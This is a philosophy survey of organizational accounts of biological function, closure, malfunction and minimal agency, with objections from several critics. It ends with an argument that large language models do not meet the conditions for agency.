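Organizational theorists claim that the dependences among an organism's constraints determine which parts have functions, what counts as performing them well or badly, and what goal the whole organism has. A biologist could map all of these dependences without mentioning what any part is for. The theorists base their claim on a 2009 definition of function and on an argument that closure gives rise to purposes and norms.

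### Three conditions for having a function

Let T be a type of trait, such as the heart, let S be a system that has it, and let O be the organization of S. According to Mossio and colleagues, T has a function if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. *Contribution*: T helps to maintain O.
2. *Production*: O exerts constraints under which S produces and maintains T.
3. *Differentiation*: S produces distinct structures that contribute to its upkeep in different ways.

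The heart meets the contribution condition because it keeps blood moving through the body, and the body couldn't survive without this. It meets the production condition because the body grows the heart and maintains its tissue. The body is also differentiated, since it makes lungs, kidneys and many other structures that help maintain it in other ways.

Oxygen also helps to maintain an animal's body, and the body is as differentiated as before, but the animal doesn't produce the oxygen it breathes. Mossio and colleagues therefore say that oxygen is *useful* but has no function, and they say the same of food and gravity. We can still say what oxygen is for in the body, but the animal's need for it doesn't explain why there is oxygen in the air. Kant made much the same point about the pines and the sand.

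A trait must contribute to maintaining the organization, not just itself. Gerhard Schlosser and Peter McLaughlin had earlier defined a trait's function, roughly, as the effect by which the trait brings about its own continuation or reproduction. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, point out that this definition may give a function to a tumour, because tumours reproduce themselves effectively. A tumour doesn't help maintain the body, so it fails the contribution condition.

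Mossio and colleagues explain differentiation with a chemical example. A molecule that catalyses the production of copies of itself contributes to the system's upkeep in only one way, however complicated it is, so nothing in the system has a function. If some of the molecules begin to produce a second kind, which forms a membrane and keeps the raw materials concentrated, the catalyst and the membrane contribute in different ways, so both can have functions. A candle flame is not differentiated, because the many chemicals in it all help to produce a single pattern, the flame.

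### From closure to purposes and norms

A part can meet all three conditions without its being obvious why it is *supposed* to do anything. Mossio and colleagues' argument that it is has seven steps:

1. A self-maintaining system exists only while certain far-from-equilibrium conditions hold.
2. In a system with closure, the system's own activity is necessary, though not sufficient, for keeping up some of these conditions.
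3. A process that is subject to closure therefore helps to maintain the conditions for its own existence.
4. So we can explain why the process exists in such systems by citing what it does.
5. Since the system's existence depends on its activity, that activity is relevant to the system itself, whatever an observer thinks of it.
6. The system must behave in certain ways, because otherwise it would cease to exist.
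7. The system's conditions of existence are therefore the norms of its activity.

Steps 1 to 4 are meant to justify teleology. They explain why a heart continues to exist better than they explain how an embryo first grows one. Mossio and Bich accordingly describe closure as a form of self-maintenance, which they distinguish from self-generation.

The remaining steps concern norms. The standard in step 7 doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, because whether a system would fall apart without a certain process is a matter of fact. But the "must" in step 6 might only mean that the process is a necessary condition, and Corti (2023) argues in *Organizational normativity and teleology* that no norm follows directly from a necessary condition.

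Mossio and colleagues use the same reasoning to attribute goals to the system, and they identify its goal states with the stable states in which it can exist. Mossio and Bich object that the cybernetic notion of a goal does not distinguish between a temperature range that a designer chose and one that the system needs in order to exist. A thermostat works as well set to 15 degrees as to 20, but a human body that kept itself at 15 degrees would die.

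Some processes tend towards a final state, as when a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. In *Organisational teleology 2.0*, Bich (2024) calls this directionality and denies that the final state is a goal, because it is an effect of the process and plays no causal role in it.

### How the meaning of closure changed

In 2009 the argument also applied to candle flames. Mossio and colleagues then used "closure" to mean any circular dependence between a large-scale pattern and the small-scale processes that make it up. A flame and its combustion reactions depend on each other in this way, so the flame had closure, and therefore norms and a goal. Only the differentiation condition prevented its parts from having functions.

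Two years later, Saborido and colleagues used "closure" more narrowly, to mean the mutual dependence of a *set* of constraints, each of which makes its own contribution to the system's upkeep. Closure now included differentiation, so they could shorten the third condition in the definition to "S realizes organizational closure". They described the new version as slightly different in terminology.

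Mossio and Bich's paper on teleology uses closure in the narrower sense, which requires both mutual dependence and a division of labour. On this account, a flame or a hurricane doesn't realize closure and its parts have no functions, because it generates at most one constraint, its own overall pattern. A flame does have closure in the 2009 sense.

The change did not affect whether a flame's parts have functions, but it did affect whether the flame has a purpose. In the 2009 account, closure was enough for purpose, so the flame had one. Mossio and Bich instead base purpose on *self-constraint*, in which a system generates some of the constraints that act on its own activity. Closure is the form that self-constraint takes in organisms. Researchers disagree about whether flames constrain themselves or whether outside conditions fully determine their behavior. If flames constrain themselves,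 Mossio and Bich accept that they are minimally teleological.

### Functions an organism can do without

People survive the loss of their sight, though seeing is surely a function of the eyes. This might seem to conflict with the claim that norms come from conditions of existence, if that claim means that an organism has to die whenever one of its parts stops working.

Mossio and colleagues deal with this by introducing *regimes of self-maintenance*. A regime is a specific organization that a member of a class, such as human beings, can adopt without ceasing to exist or leaving the class, and a class can have several regimes. A trait has a function if the regime that the individual has adopted depends on it. The function is indispensable if every regime open to members of the class depends on the trait.

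A sighted person finds food and gets around largely by using their eyes. If the eyes fail, the person has to shift to another regime, with other ways of doing these things. The eyes therefore have a function, but a dispensable one. The heart's function is indispensable because no human regime can do without the circulation of blood. Mossio and colleagues add that the distinction is relative to an environment. In a hospital, for example, a machine can briefly take over the heart's pumping, though the patient still needs circulation.

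A trait can also have different functions in different regimes. Its *primary* function is the contribution it makes in the most basic regime that produces and maintains it, and its *secondary* functions belong to more complex regimes. The nose's primary function is to warm and moisten air, but where people wear glasses it may have the secondary function of holding them up. The heart's noise may also have a secondary function, because doctors listen to hearts to diagnose disease, which helps to keep people alive and so helps to maintain their hearts. Heart noise is the usual example of an effect that is not a function, so the organizational account is more permissive here than most theories.

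Mossio and colleagues expect primary functions to match selected effects in many cases, because the most basic organization is probably also the oldest. But the two can differ when a trait has stopped helping its bearer or has only just begun to, because in the organizational account a trait's function depends on what it does now.

### Malfunction

A diseased heart that cannot pump doesn't contribute to maintaining the body. The contribution condition therefore seems to imply that it has no function, and so can't be malfunctioning.

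Mossio and colleagues reply that functions belong to *types* of trait within a class of systems. Hearts have the function of pumping in human beings who live under a given regime. A particular heart is dysfunctional if the body still produces and maintains it but it does not make the contribution that defines the function. The body then has to compensate or, if the function is dispensable, shift to another regime.

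This covers complete failure better than poor performance. A heart that pumps badly still helps keep its owner alive, and it isn't clear how badly it must pump to count as malfunctioning. Saborido and Moreno (2015), in *Biological pathology from an organizational perspective*, take up this problem in the philosophy of medicine. In Christopher Boorse's influential theory of disease, a part is diseased if it works less efficiently than is typical for that part in members of the species of the same sex and age. Peter Schwartz objects that statistics don't determine how far below typical is too far. Marc Ereshefsky goes further and argues that any judgment of malfunction involves human values.

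Saborido and Moreno try to find the line within the organism. They observe that organisms regulate themselves, with a particular subsystem modifying how the others work in response to disturbances inside or outside the body. They draw on Ezequiel Di Paolo's definition of *adaptivity*, the capacity of a system to detect that it is heading towards the limits of its viability and change course before it gets there. An adaptive organism relies on its organs to work within a certain range and adjust when conditions change. An organ that can't do so is malfunctioning, even if the organism survives.

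A heart that beats steadily at rest but doesn't speed up when its owner runs meets the contribution condition, since it keeps its owner alive. On this view it still malfunctions, because it doesn't respond to regulation as the rest of the body needs. This standard is stricter than bare survival, but it still comes from the organism rather than from a doctor or a table of averages. It is less clear how the standard would apply to a part that the organism hardly regulates.

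### Reproductive traits

Semen is a problem for the definition because biologists say it has the function of fertilizing the egg, but no single organism meets all the conditions. A male animal's body produces semen, but the semen does nothing to maintain that body. Semen contributes to the existence of the offspring, but the offspring didn't produce it.

In 2006 Craig Delancey concluded that organizational theorists need two definitions of function, one for traits that sustain the organism they belong to and one for traits that produce new instances of their type, usually in another organism. In 2009 Mossio and colleagues suggested instead that reproductive traits might have their functions within the larger systems that organisms belong to, such as lineages and ecosystems. They admitted that they had no worked-out theory of such systems. Delancey had already objected to a similar proposal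 by Christensen and Bickhard, arguing that it is hard to see how a species or population is a complex system of the right kind.

Saborido and colleagues set this suggestion aside in 2011. They find it plausible that an ecosystem maintains itself, but don't think this is why we say semen has a function. Their own solution starts from the fact that self-maintenance takes time. An animal that stops breathing is in danger almost at once, while one that stops eating can survive for days, so we have to watch for longer to see the stomach maintain the organization that maintains it. Meanwhile the animal is replacing its materials, and over its lifetime it develops from an embryo into an adult.

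If each stage of an animal's life were a separate system, one system would produce its stomach and another would benefit from it. No system would maintain itself, so no trait would have a function. Any organizational account must therefore treat the stages as a single system. Saborido and colleagues say this is justified because each stage passes its organization on to the next through a continuous material connection.

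Saborido and colleagues then argue that parents and offspring are connected in the same way. Reproduction differs from copying a document because, as the philosopher James Griesemer emphasized, parts of the parent become parts of the offspring. A parent and its offspring thus make up one self-maintaining organization that lasts longer than either of them. This organization produces semen, which helps to maintain it, so semen meets the same conditions as the heart. In their view, the two cases differ only in the length of time we consider.

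Treating parent and offspring as one organization gives a single definition of function, provided that material continuity is enough to unite them. It also means that what is good for this longer-lived system can be bad for the individual. Pacific salmon, for example, die after spawning, so their reproductive traits serve the longer-lived system but harm the individual.

### Regulatory control

Regulation was first used to explain malfunction, but Bich has since made it the basis of purposiveness. He criticizes the account he and Mossio gave as too narrow. On that account, a system has a purpose because it maintains itself by building and replacing its own parts, and it goes on existing simply by continuing to do so. But conditions change around and inside real organisms, so they have to choose and adjust their activities in response.

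The imaginary cell with a membrane, an enzyme and a template shows the difference. If the membrane tears, the enzyme goes on helping to make lipids at its usual rate, which is enough to make up for normal wear but may be too slow to repair the tear. A second version of the cell also produces a molecule that responds to membrane damage by speeding up the enzyme until the tear has closed. Both versions have closure, but only the second adjusts its own processes to suit the circumstances.

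Bich proposes to base purposiveness on this kind of control. He expects the revised account to capture the variety of things organisms do to stay alive, and to apply to real organisms as well as simplified models. On the earlier account, a system either achieved closure and had a purpose or it didn't, and one could say little more about how it pursued that purpose.

The revision makes the unregulated cell harder to classify. It was fully teleological on the earlier account, but it lacks the control that Bich now regards as the basis of biological purpose. Control also can't replace the argument from closure, because a thermostat too changes what a heater does when circumstances change. The molecule that speeds up the enzyme differs from a thermostat because the cell produces it and both will fall apart if the membrane isn't repaired.

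## Objections to organizational theories of function, and the replies

Critics have argued that the organizational account attributes functions to some things that plainly have none and excludes others that plainly have them. Some also argue that, even where it picks out the right parts, it doesn't show that those parts are supposed to do anything.

### Processes that keep themselves going

Garson (2017) argues in *Against Organizational Functions* that the organizational account is too liberal. He treats it as a family of theories that share the idea that a particular trait can acquire a function by contributing to a complex, organized system and thereby to its own persistence. In the basic version he attacks, a trait has a function if what it does helps it persist within a generation or multiply across generations.

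Christopher Boorse raised objections of this sort against Wright in 1976. In one of his examples, a gas leak in a laboratory knocks out any scientist who comes to seal it. Nobody thinks that knocking out scientists is the leak's function. Yet Wright's formula seems to imply that it is, since the leak persists because it knocks people out, and their being knocked out is a result of the leak.

Closure of constraints excludes the gas leak. The hole is a constraint, since it channels the gas and stays the same while the gas flows. But in a closed set, each constraint depends on another to produce or repair it, whereas the hole needs no repair and stays open because the unconscious scientist doesn't close it. Organizational theorists similarly exclude billiard balls that bounce off one another forever on a frictionless table, because the balls keep each other moving but don't make or maintain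 each other.

Garson's other example, panic disorder, is harder to answer because it occurs in a body that does have closure. A panic attack leaves a person more nervous and alters adrenal activity, and both changes make another attack more likely. The attacks therefore help perpetuate the disorder, which gives them a function on the basic version of the theory, though most people would call the disorder a dysfunction.

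Saborido and colleagues' reply about tumours also applies to the panic. To have a function, a trait must help maintain the organism's organization, not just itself. The panic can't count as a closed system of its own, because it belongs to a larger one. So it has a function only if it helps maintain the person, and it doesn't seem to.

This reply fits badly with the idea that an organism can adopt different regimes of self-maintenance. Someone with panic disorder may have built a way of life around it, avoiding crowds and leaving the shopping to relatives. If this is a regime, and the attacks help to maintain it, then the attacks have a function after all. A theorist could object that the person would live at least as well without them. But the account says that the nose can have the function of holding up glasses, even though the wearer would live at least as well with contact lenses.

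Other critics doubt that closure excludes even a candle flame. Mossio and Bich say a flame generates at most one constraint, its overall pattern. But an investigator could count the hot zone and the rising air current as separate constraints. The heat drives the current, and the current brings in the oxygen that keeps the zone hot, so each helps maintain the other. We can't tell from the definition of closure whether these are two constraints or two aspects of one pattern.

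It is also unclear why the number of constraints should matter. The argument for norms relies on the fact that a self-maintaining system would cease to exist without its own activity, which is true of a flame however many constraints it has. Requiring several constraints may correctly exclude flames, but it doesn't explain why only a system with several can fail at something.

Garson examines three ways organizational theorists have tried to avoid the liberality objection and concludes that all three fail. His examples are most damaging to versions of the theory that rely on self-maintenance alone. Closure of constraints deals convincingly with the gas leak, but whether it can handle panic disorder and the flame is open to dispute.

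### Reproduction and the return of history

Saborido and colleagues attributed a function to semen by treating parent and offspring as a single self-maintaining organization, or "encompassing system". Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez replied in 2016 that this turns the organizational account into another etiological theory, which explains a trait's function by how the trait came to exist. Selected-effect theories are the best known of these.

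One objection uses the example of semen from a donkey alive today. According to organizational theories, the semen has a function only if it helps to maintain the system that contains it and the system produces it because of such contributions. But this semen did not help to produce itself. It exists because earlier semen helped the donkey's ancestors to reproduce, which is the explanation a selected-effect theorist would give.

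If this is right, the organizational account is open to the same charge of epiphenomenalism that Mossio and colleagues brought against selected-effect theories, because the function of the donkey's semen would depend on what other semen did and not on anything it does itself.

The problem extends beyond reproductive organs. Greylag geese have calls that stop their young from trying to fly too early, and these calls are no use to the parents. Artiga and Martínez also argue that hearts have helped to maintain the donkey lineage, because a donkey without a heart leaves no offspring. If the lineage gives semen its function, they see no principled reason why it shouldn't also give the heart its function. The whole theory would then be etiological in their sense.

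Critics draw a stranger conclusion from the requirement that a trait must both contribute to the system and be maintained by it. No single sample of semen meets both conditions, they argue, so an organizational theorist would have to treat the semen of many generations as one object scattered over time. A man's semen would then be the same object as his father's, even though their hearts would be different objects.

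Mossio and Saborido (2016), in *Functions, organization and etiology*, accept that their account is etiological in Wright's sense, because it explains why a trait exists by citing the trait's effects. They deny that the explanation must refer to the trait's ancestors. In their view, Artiga and Martínez misunderstand closure and therefore confuse the encompassing system with the lineage.

Mossio and Saborido say that closure is a pattern of dependence considered apart from time. At time t₁ an animal's heart helps to maintain its lungs, at t₂ the lungs help to maintain the heart, and at t₃ the heart helps to maintain the lungs again. These events form a chain, and we get a circle only by ignoring the difference in time and treating the heart at t₁ and the heart at t₃ as the same. Mossio and Saborido apply the same reasoning across generations. A foal's heart maintains its lungs in much the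 same way as its mother's heart maintains hers, so we can describe the whole chain as one organization. The description doesn't depend on some of the animals being parents of others.

Observing such a pattern takes time, but a trait can have a function without having performed it before. Mossio and Saborido allow that a trait could perform its function only once in the history of life, if the trait lasted long enough to have its effect. Because a trait's present contribution can also belong to the pattern, they conclude that organizational functions are not epiphenomenal. They accept that the scattered semen samples from different generations are instances of the same functional trait. They add that we already treat a heart at different moments this way, and they leave open whether the trait is one object or a type with many instances.

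The comparison with the heart is of limited help, because we can't follow semen from one generation to the next as we can follow a heart from one moment to the next. Following the heart gives us a reason to call it the same heart that doesn't depend on the theory. Similarity is not enough to establish sameness, because the hearts of two unrelated donkeys are similar too. Mossio and Saborido therefore also require a continuous chain of dependences among constraints. But between a donkey and its offspring, this chain includes reproduction, the relation they said was irrelevant.

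A pattern considered apart from time can't by itself explain why a particular trait exists today, because the trait's causes came earlier. Mossio and Saborido point out that Wright's formula can also cover the future, so a heart's pumping now may explain why the heart will be there tomorrow. This works well for hearts but less well for semen, because today's semen can at most help to explain the existence of other semen.

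Artiga and Martínez's argument is strong for traits that benefit only the next generation. It is weaker for hearts, because a donkey has closure by itself, which gives a theorist a reason to look for the heart's function within the donkey.

### Parts that contribute nothing

Most semen never fertilizes an egg, yet biologists say its function is to fertilize eggs. A theory that ties functions to present contributions has to explain how a part can have a function it isn't performing. Artiga and Martínez doubt that the organizational account can do this without appealing to history, and they cite Artiga (2011), *Re-Organizing Organizational Accounts of Function*, for the details.

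To explain malfunction, Mossio and colleagues argued that functions belong to types of trait. Saborido and Moreno later appealed to regulation, distinguishing two orders of norms in an organism, the basic norms of self-maintenance and the norms of regulation. On their account, a malfunctioning part satisfies the basic norms but not the regulatory ones.

Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, considers the two orders unnecessarily complicated. He also objects that the definition leaves out standard cases of malfunction. A heart that has stopped pumping, for example, doesn't fit because it breaks the basic norm as well.

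Barandiaran starts instead from viability, the range of conditions within which an organism can go on existing. An organism's parts rely on one another to do things at certain rates. The blood has to move at a certain pace, for instance, and the body has to replace the sugar it uses. Together, these requirements make up what he calls a normative field, which determines the direction and speed of the change that each part needs to bring about. He distinguishes three kinds of failure:

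- A part is *subfunctional* if it acts in the right direction but too slowly.
- It is *malfunctional* if it acts but not in the right direction.
- It is *nonfunctional* if it does nothing, or if what it does has no effect on the organism's viability.

He illustrates the dependence among parts with a minimal chemical system:

A → B + W  
B → C + M  
C + F → 2A

F is food, W is waste, and M is a molecule that forms the membrane around the system. Suppose that A also breaks down by itself. To maintain the supply of A, the last reaction has to make it at least as fast as the breakdown and the first reaction together use it up. The last reaction is subfunctional if it makes A too slowly, nonfunctional if it stops, and malfunctional if a change in the chemistry makes it destroy A.

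This describes poor performance better than a simple distinction between contributing and not contributing. But it has trouble with parts that do nothing. A stopped heart doesn't pump, and neither does a gallstone that causes no symptoms. To say that only the heart is failing to pump, we need a reason to connect the heart with pumping. We could say that it pumped yesterday and that the rest of the body still relies on it. But a heart valve that has been defective since before birth has never worked properly, and we can recognize its defect only by comparing the child with other people.

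Garson argues in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function* that the mainstream theories that claim to do without history all rely on it. Boorse's theory, for example, relies on history to define what is statistically typical, and the causal-role theory relies on it to make sense of dysfunction. His critics answer that he misinterprets these theories and assumes too much about what a definition of function should do.

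An organizational theorist could allow some history into the theory and say that the child's valve and a parent's working valve are instances of the same trait in a longer-lived organization. The account of malfunction would then depend on identifying traits across generations. Mossio and Saborido leave open whether a trait is one object or a type, and they concede that the answer might matter for malfunction. The child's valve would also have its function regardless of what it has done, which is the feature of selected-effect theories that organizational theorists wanted to avoid.

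### Conditions of existence and norms

Even if organizational theorists could identify exactly the right systems and parts, they would still have to show that the parts ought to do what they do. They argue that a system must behave in certain ways because otherwise it would cease to exist.

Corti argues that the theory's notion of a "condition of existence" is causal and doesn't establish a norm. In the theory, one constraint is a condition of existence for another if it has a causal influence that enables the other to exist. "If the heart stops, the body will die" therefore describes a causal dependence, and it doesn't follow that the heart ought to pump. Organizational theorists add that an organism provides some of its own conditions of existence, but Corti replies that this is another causal fact and doesn't establish a norm either.

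Conditional facts of this kind are very common. A snow crystal must stay cold or it will melt, but a crystal that melts has not failed at anything. Similarly, the laboratory leak must knock out the scientists or they will seal it. Corti thinks examples like Garson's have force because they satisfy the same conditional as the heart. If Corti is right, adding conditions to exclude the examples doesn't repair the argument.

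Corti also distinguishes evaluations of something as good or bad from standards of correctness, which specify what ought to happen. A theory of malfunction needs a standard of correctness, because it has to show that a stopped heart isn't doing what it is supposed to do. It is fairly natural to say that a stopped heart is bad for an animal, but that is only an evaluation.

A growing tumour causes the body to grow new blood vessels towards it, and it must do so or it will starve and cease to exist. If needing to do something in order to keep existing were enough for a norm, the tumour ought to attract blood vessels.

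A theorist can reply that the tumour lacks closure, so the relevant norms are the patient's. But then closure determines whose conditions of existence count, and the theorist needs to explain why it should. The reply also doesn't cover the tumour's cells. A cancer cell makes its own membrane and enzymes, so it seems to have closure as much as a healthy cell does. The argument from conditions of existence therefore gives the cell and the patient different norms, even though the patient may survive only if the cell dies.

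The theorist could accept this result and say that norms are always relative to a system. A tapeworm's hooks have the function of holding on to the gut, whatever they do to the host, and biologists have no trouble talking this way. But the norms then describe only what each system needs to continue, and a sceptic never denied that systems have such needs. When a doctor kills cancer cells to save a patient, the theory doesn't explain why the patient's norms should prevail over the cancer's.

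The philosopher John Searle has a simpler explanation, which is that functions exist because we value life and survival. Weber, in *How Objective Are Biological Functions?*, disagrees. He analyses a statement about function as a relation among four things:

1. a part, such as the heart;
2. an activity, such as pumping blood;
3. a type of system;
4. a goal state, such as survival or evolutionary fitness.

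Once we have specified all four, the statement is true if the goal state depends on the part's activity and false if it doesn't. Such dependences exist whether or not we are interested in survival, though that interest may explain why biologists look for them.

Weber is right that these statements can be objectively true, but similar statements about other goal states can be equally true. If we choose the persistence of a panic disorder as the goal state, panic attacks do in fact serve it. The organizational account was supposed to explain why survival is an organism's own goal rather than one we choose for it.

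Corti suggests that organizational theorists might do better to stipulate the connection between organization and norms, by saying that a part of a closed system ought to do whatever the system needs to continue existing. Whether a given heart meets this standard would still be a matter of fact. But someone else could stipulate the same standard for flames, so the theorists would need a reason to prefer their own version, and Corti acknowledges that the strategy needs more work. Li (2026), in *Relational Normativity*, also denies that organizational structure alone explains why a heart ought to pump, and proposes an account based on fragility.

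### Reading closure as a model

Rider's proposal in *Philosophy of Science* to treat closure as a model is partly a reply to Garson. A single odd case can refute a definition by necessary and sufficient conditions, but Rider compares closure with Sadi Carnot's ideal heat engine. Carnot used it to understand work and efficiency in real engines, not as a plan for an engine that anyone could build.

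Rider's examples include a model of how breast tissue takes shape. Montévil, the biologist Ana Soto and their colleagues studied breast cells in a three-dimensional culture containing fibres. Their model has five interacting layers of constraints, including nutrients and mechanical forces, and its cells can push on their neighbours, divide, move at random or die. Researchers can add or remove constraints to see what each contributes. Other researchers have used closure to model the small ecosystem inside a bromeliad, a tropical plant.

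Montévil and Mossio have not clearly endorsed this reading. They wrote that they were only describing general features that later models might use, not offering a model of real biological systems. Rider acknowledges this but thinks they should see themselves as model-builders.

On this reading, the liberality objection is much weaker. Rider cites Daniel Dennett's answer to a thought experiment by Ned Block, in which the people of China signal to one another by radio as neurons do. Block wanted to cast doubt on computational theories of mind, since it is hard to believe that the nation would be conscious. Dennett answered that researchers have to oversimplify, and that this doesn't discredit their methods. But his answer leaves open whether the nation would be conscious, just as Rider's reading leaves open whether a candle flame has a purpose.

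The reproduction objection also becomes easier to answer. A biologist can model parent and offspring as one system to study inheritance and as two to study digestion, without deciding which they really are. Mossio and Saborido's decision to ignore the passage of time would then be an ordinary simplification.

Organizational theories still have trouble explaining malfunction and normativity. A model of the circulation can specify what the heart contributes when everything goes well, and a biologist can then describe how a diseased heart differs. But when a real gas departs from the ideal gas law, we say that the law is inexact, not that the gas is malfunctioning. To say that the heart is malfunctioning, rather than that the model is inexact, we need a standard that applies to the heart, and the model doesn't provide one.

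Rider recognizes that organizational theorists want to describe what living things are, not just offer a useful way of studying them. They still have to answer Corti's objection unless they give up that ambition, in which case closure has a role much closer to the one Kant gave to purpose, as a guide for investigating organisms.

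## Minimal agency

A system can maintain itself without doing anything that looks like action. When the raw materials around it run out, the imaginary cell with a membrane, an enzyme and a template dies where it is, whereas a bacterium swims towards a better supply. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde try to explain what makes the swimming an action in *Defining Agency* (2009).

Researchers in AI and robotics already had many definitions of an agent. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, for example, applies the word to anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. But a definition of agency ought to explain what acting is, and this one uses the idea without explaining it. Barandiaran and colleagues start from the idea, common to most of the definitions, that an agent does something by itself, in an environment, according to some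 goal or norm. They turn this into three conditions: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

### The three conditions

*Individuality* means that the system sets itself apart from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only for someone who works there. A robot is more of a unit because its parts move together, but a designer or observer must still say what counts as working well. If every individual needed an observer to pick it out, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. Some individuals must therefore set themselves apart, as a cell does by producing its own membrane and the reactions inside it.

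*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system itself, and not only its surroundings, modulates how the two interact. Barandiaran and colleagues first consider two simpler ideas. One is that an agent supplies the energy for what it does, but a gliding bird takes most of its energy from the wind and still steers. The other is that changes in the agent statistically predict later changes in the interaction. But the statistics would hardly differ between a person who dives off a cliff into the sea and one who falls, because gravity and air resistance dominate both descents after the first split second.

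They settle on modulation, which they write like this:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)  
dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)  
Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetric between agent and environment. The last one is not, because for a period T the agent's own state changes some of those conditions, p. A diver's leg muscles, for example, take the diver from standing on rock to free fall, and gravity then produces the motion. So an agent doesn't have to be in control all the time. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often chooses what to treat as a condition and what as an ordinary variable, so the equations can't identify agents by themselves.

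*Normativity* means that the modulation can succeed or fail by a norm that the system's own organization generates. A planet's motion isn't normative in this sense, because the planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity.

The tremors of Parkinson's disease show why agency requires normativity. The patient's body maintains itself and produces the movements, but the tremors don't serve any of the patient's norms, so we don't call them actions.

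A kitten being warmed by its mother lacks only interactional asymmetry. The kitten maintains itself, and the warmth keeps its temperature within the range it needs, but the mother is the one who moves closer. The same is true of a cell when a substance crosses its membrane by passive osmosis, because the cell may benefit from the flow but doesn't direct it.

Barandiaran and colleagues give no example that lacks only individuality, and they don't think there could be one. Norms and modulation have to belong to some system, so individuality is a precondition of both. A thermostat modulates the heating according to the householder's norm rather than its own, so it isn't a counterexample. The individuality condition therefore excludes little that the other two don't already exclude, and it mainly serves to specify which system the norms belong to.

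### The bacterium and the patient

The full definition makes agency relative to a particular interaction, or "coupling". A system S is an agent for a coupling C with an environment E if and only if:

1. S is an open autonomous system in E. This requires that:
   - each process in S depends on at least one other process in S and enables at least one other, and would run down without the network;
   - E consists of the processes outside S that can affect S and that S affects;
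   - S depends on certain conditions that depend in turn on E.
2. S modulates C adaptively, which means that it alters the constraints on C in a way that helps to maintain some of the processes that make up S.

A bacterium climbing a sugar gradient meets the whole definition. Its metabolism makes the membrane and the reaction network, which in turn keep the metabolism going. This organization also determines what is good or bad for the bacterium, since sugar feeds the network and some other chemicals damage it.

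The bacterium swims by rotating its flagella, thin filaments that work like propellers. It swims fairly straight when they turn one way and tumbles into a new direction when they turn the other way. It tumbles less often while the sugar concentration is rising, so it travels further up the gradient than down. The sugar it absorbs supplies the metabolism that builds and powers the flagella.

None of this requires the bacterium to represent where it is. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that the bacterium has access only to a quantity that rises and falls as its flagella turn, not to the spatial gradient that we observe.

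Their example is a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism. They want the organism as a whole to do the modulating, rather than a built-in controller that follows a fixed rule regardless of the rest of the organism's state. This makes reflexes hard to classify, since a reflex can be useful to an animal while operating largely by itself. They leave open whether reflexes count as agency.

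In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) contrast the bacterium with a hospital patient in the care of a nurse. The patient has their own needs, which the nurse meets, but the patient isn't the source of what happens. Agency is relative to a coupling, so a patient who can't adjust their own drip isn't an agent with respect to the drip, but if they press a button to call the nurse, they are an agent with respect to the call.

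### From metabolism to habits

Some earlier theorists, including Moreno and Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo, tied autonomy to metabolism. Barandiaran and colleagues don't, so for them the processes that sustain one another could be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity, loops of sensing and moving, or social habits. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) traces agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy. He calls the kind of autonomy that involves sensing and moving *sensorimotor autonomy*.

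A habit tends to sustain itself. Running every morning makes the next run easier, and someone who stops for long enough loses the habit. Habits also support each other. The morning run depends on getting up early, which depends on going to bed early enough, and the run helps by making the person tired at night. On this view, a person's behaviour is organized as a large network of such habits, and the network has norms because some actions keep it together and others weaken it.

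Barandiaran and Almendros use their own work as an example. Someone who thinks of themselves as a philosopher wants to write a good paper and struggles to get the sentences right. A clumsy sentence falls short of a standard that comes from the kind of life the writer is maintaining, even though it doesn't threaten the writer's metabolism. Allowing for such standards seems an advantage over a theory that bases every norm on survival, since people care about many things that don't help them stay alive.

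If agency depends on a network of processes that sustain one another, a machine could be an agent without producing its own chemistry. Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient but not necessary for agency. In 2009 they described self-maintaining behaviour as an almost unexplored area of research and thought robots were a good way to explore it.

An obvious objection to the 2009 definition is that it counts too many things as individuals. Closure of constraints requires the members of a set to produce or repair one another, while the 2009 definition requires only that processes keep one another going. Barandiaran and Almendros likewise write that an individual "self-produces or at least self-sustains". A candle flame sustains itself, since its burning and its fuel supply keep each other going. Read literally, the definition makes the flame an autonomous system, and only the requirement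 of adaptive modulation prevents it from counting as an agent.

*A Matter of Time*, by Amahury López-Díaz and Carlos Gershenson, also argues that persisting or returning to a stable state isn't enough for agency. It groups the 2009 account with theories that equate agency with robust goal-directedness. This is a little unfair, because Barandiaran and colleagues also require the norm to come from the system. But the objection has some force when the account is applied to habits. Garson's example of panic disorder is again a problem, because a pattern that perpetuates itself would seem to have norms of its own, and a therapist who breaks it would be thwarting them.

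A defender could accept this. Bad habits do seem to have a pull of their own, and people who try to give them up often describe a conflict.

The more serious difficulty is that every habit we know of belongs to a living body. Habits reshape nerves and muscles, but metabolism makes and feeds that tissue. Human habits therefore support the claim that a living thing can have norms beyond survival, but they don't show that a network of habits could have norms without a living body.

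### The verdict on language models

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. They have revised their paper since 2024 to cover reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and models with tools and memory. They acknowledge that these systems could easily count as agents under a computational theory of mind, which identifies thinking with drawing inferences from representations. They conclude, however, that the systems are not agents under the 2009 conditions.

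A language model fails the individuality condition because people, rather than its own activity, build and maintain it. Barandiaran and Almendros add that it is hard to say what the individual would be. It could be the text passing through the model, the fixed set of operations that transform that text, or the hardware, though the hardware works the same way whatever it is computing.

A language model fails the normativity condition because acting badly does not put its existence at risk, and its standards come from outside. During training, a loss function measures how far the output is from what the trainers want, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Barandiaran and Almendros call the result *purpose-structured*, because the model learned from text that people wrote for their own purposes, and *purpose-bounded*, because further training keeps the output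 within limits that people find acceptable. They deny that the model has purposes. As evidence, they say that it can find errors in its earlier output only when someone asks.

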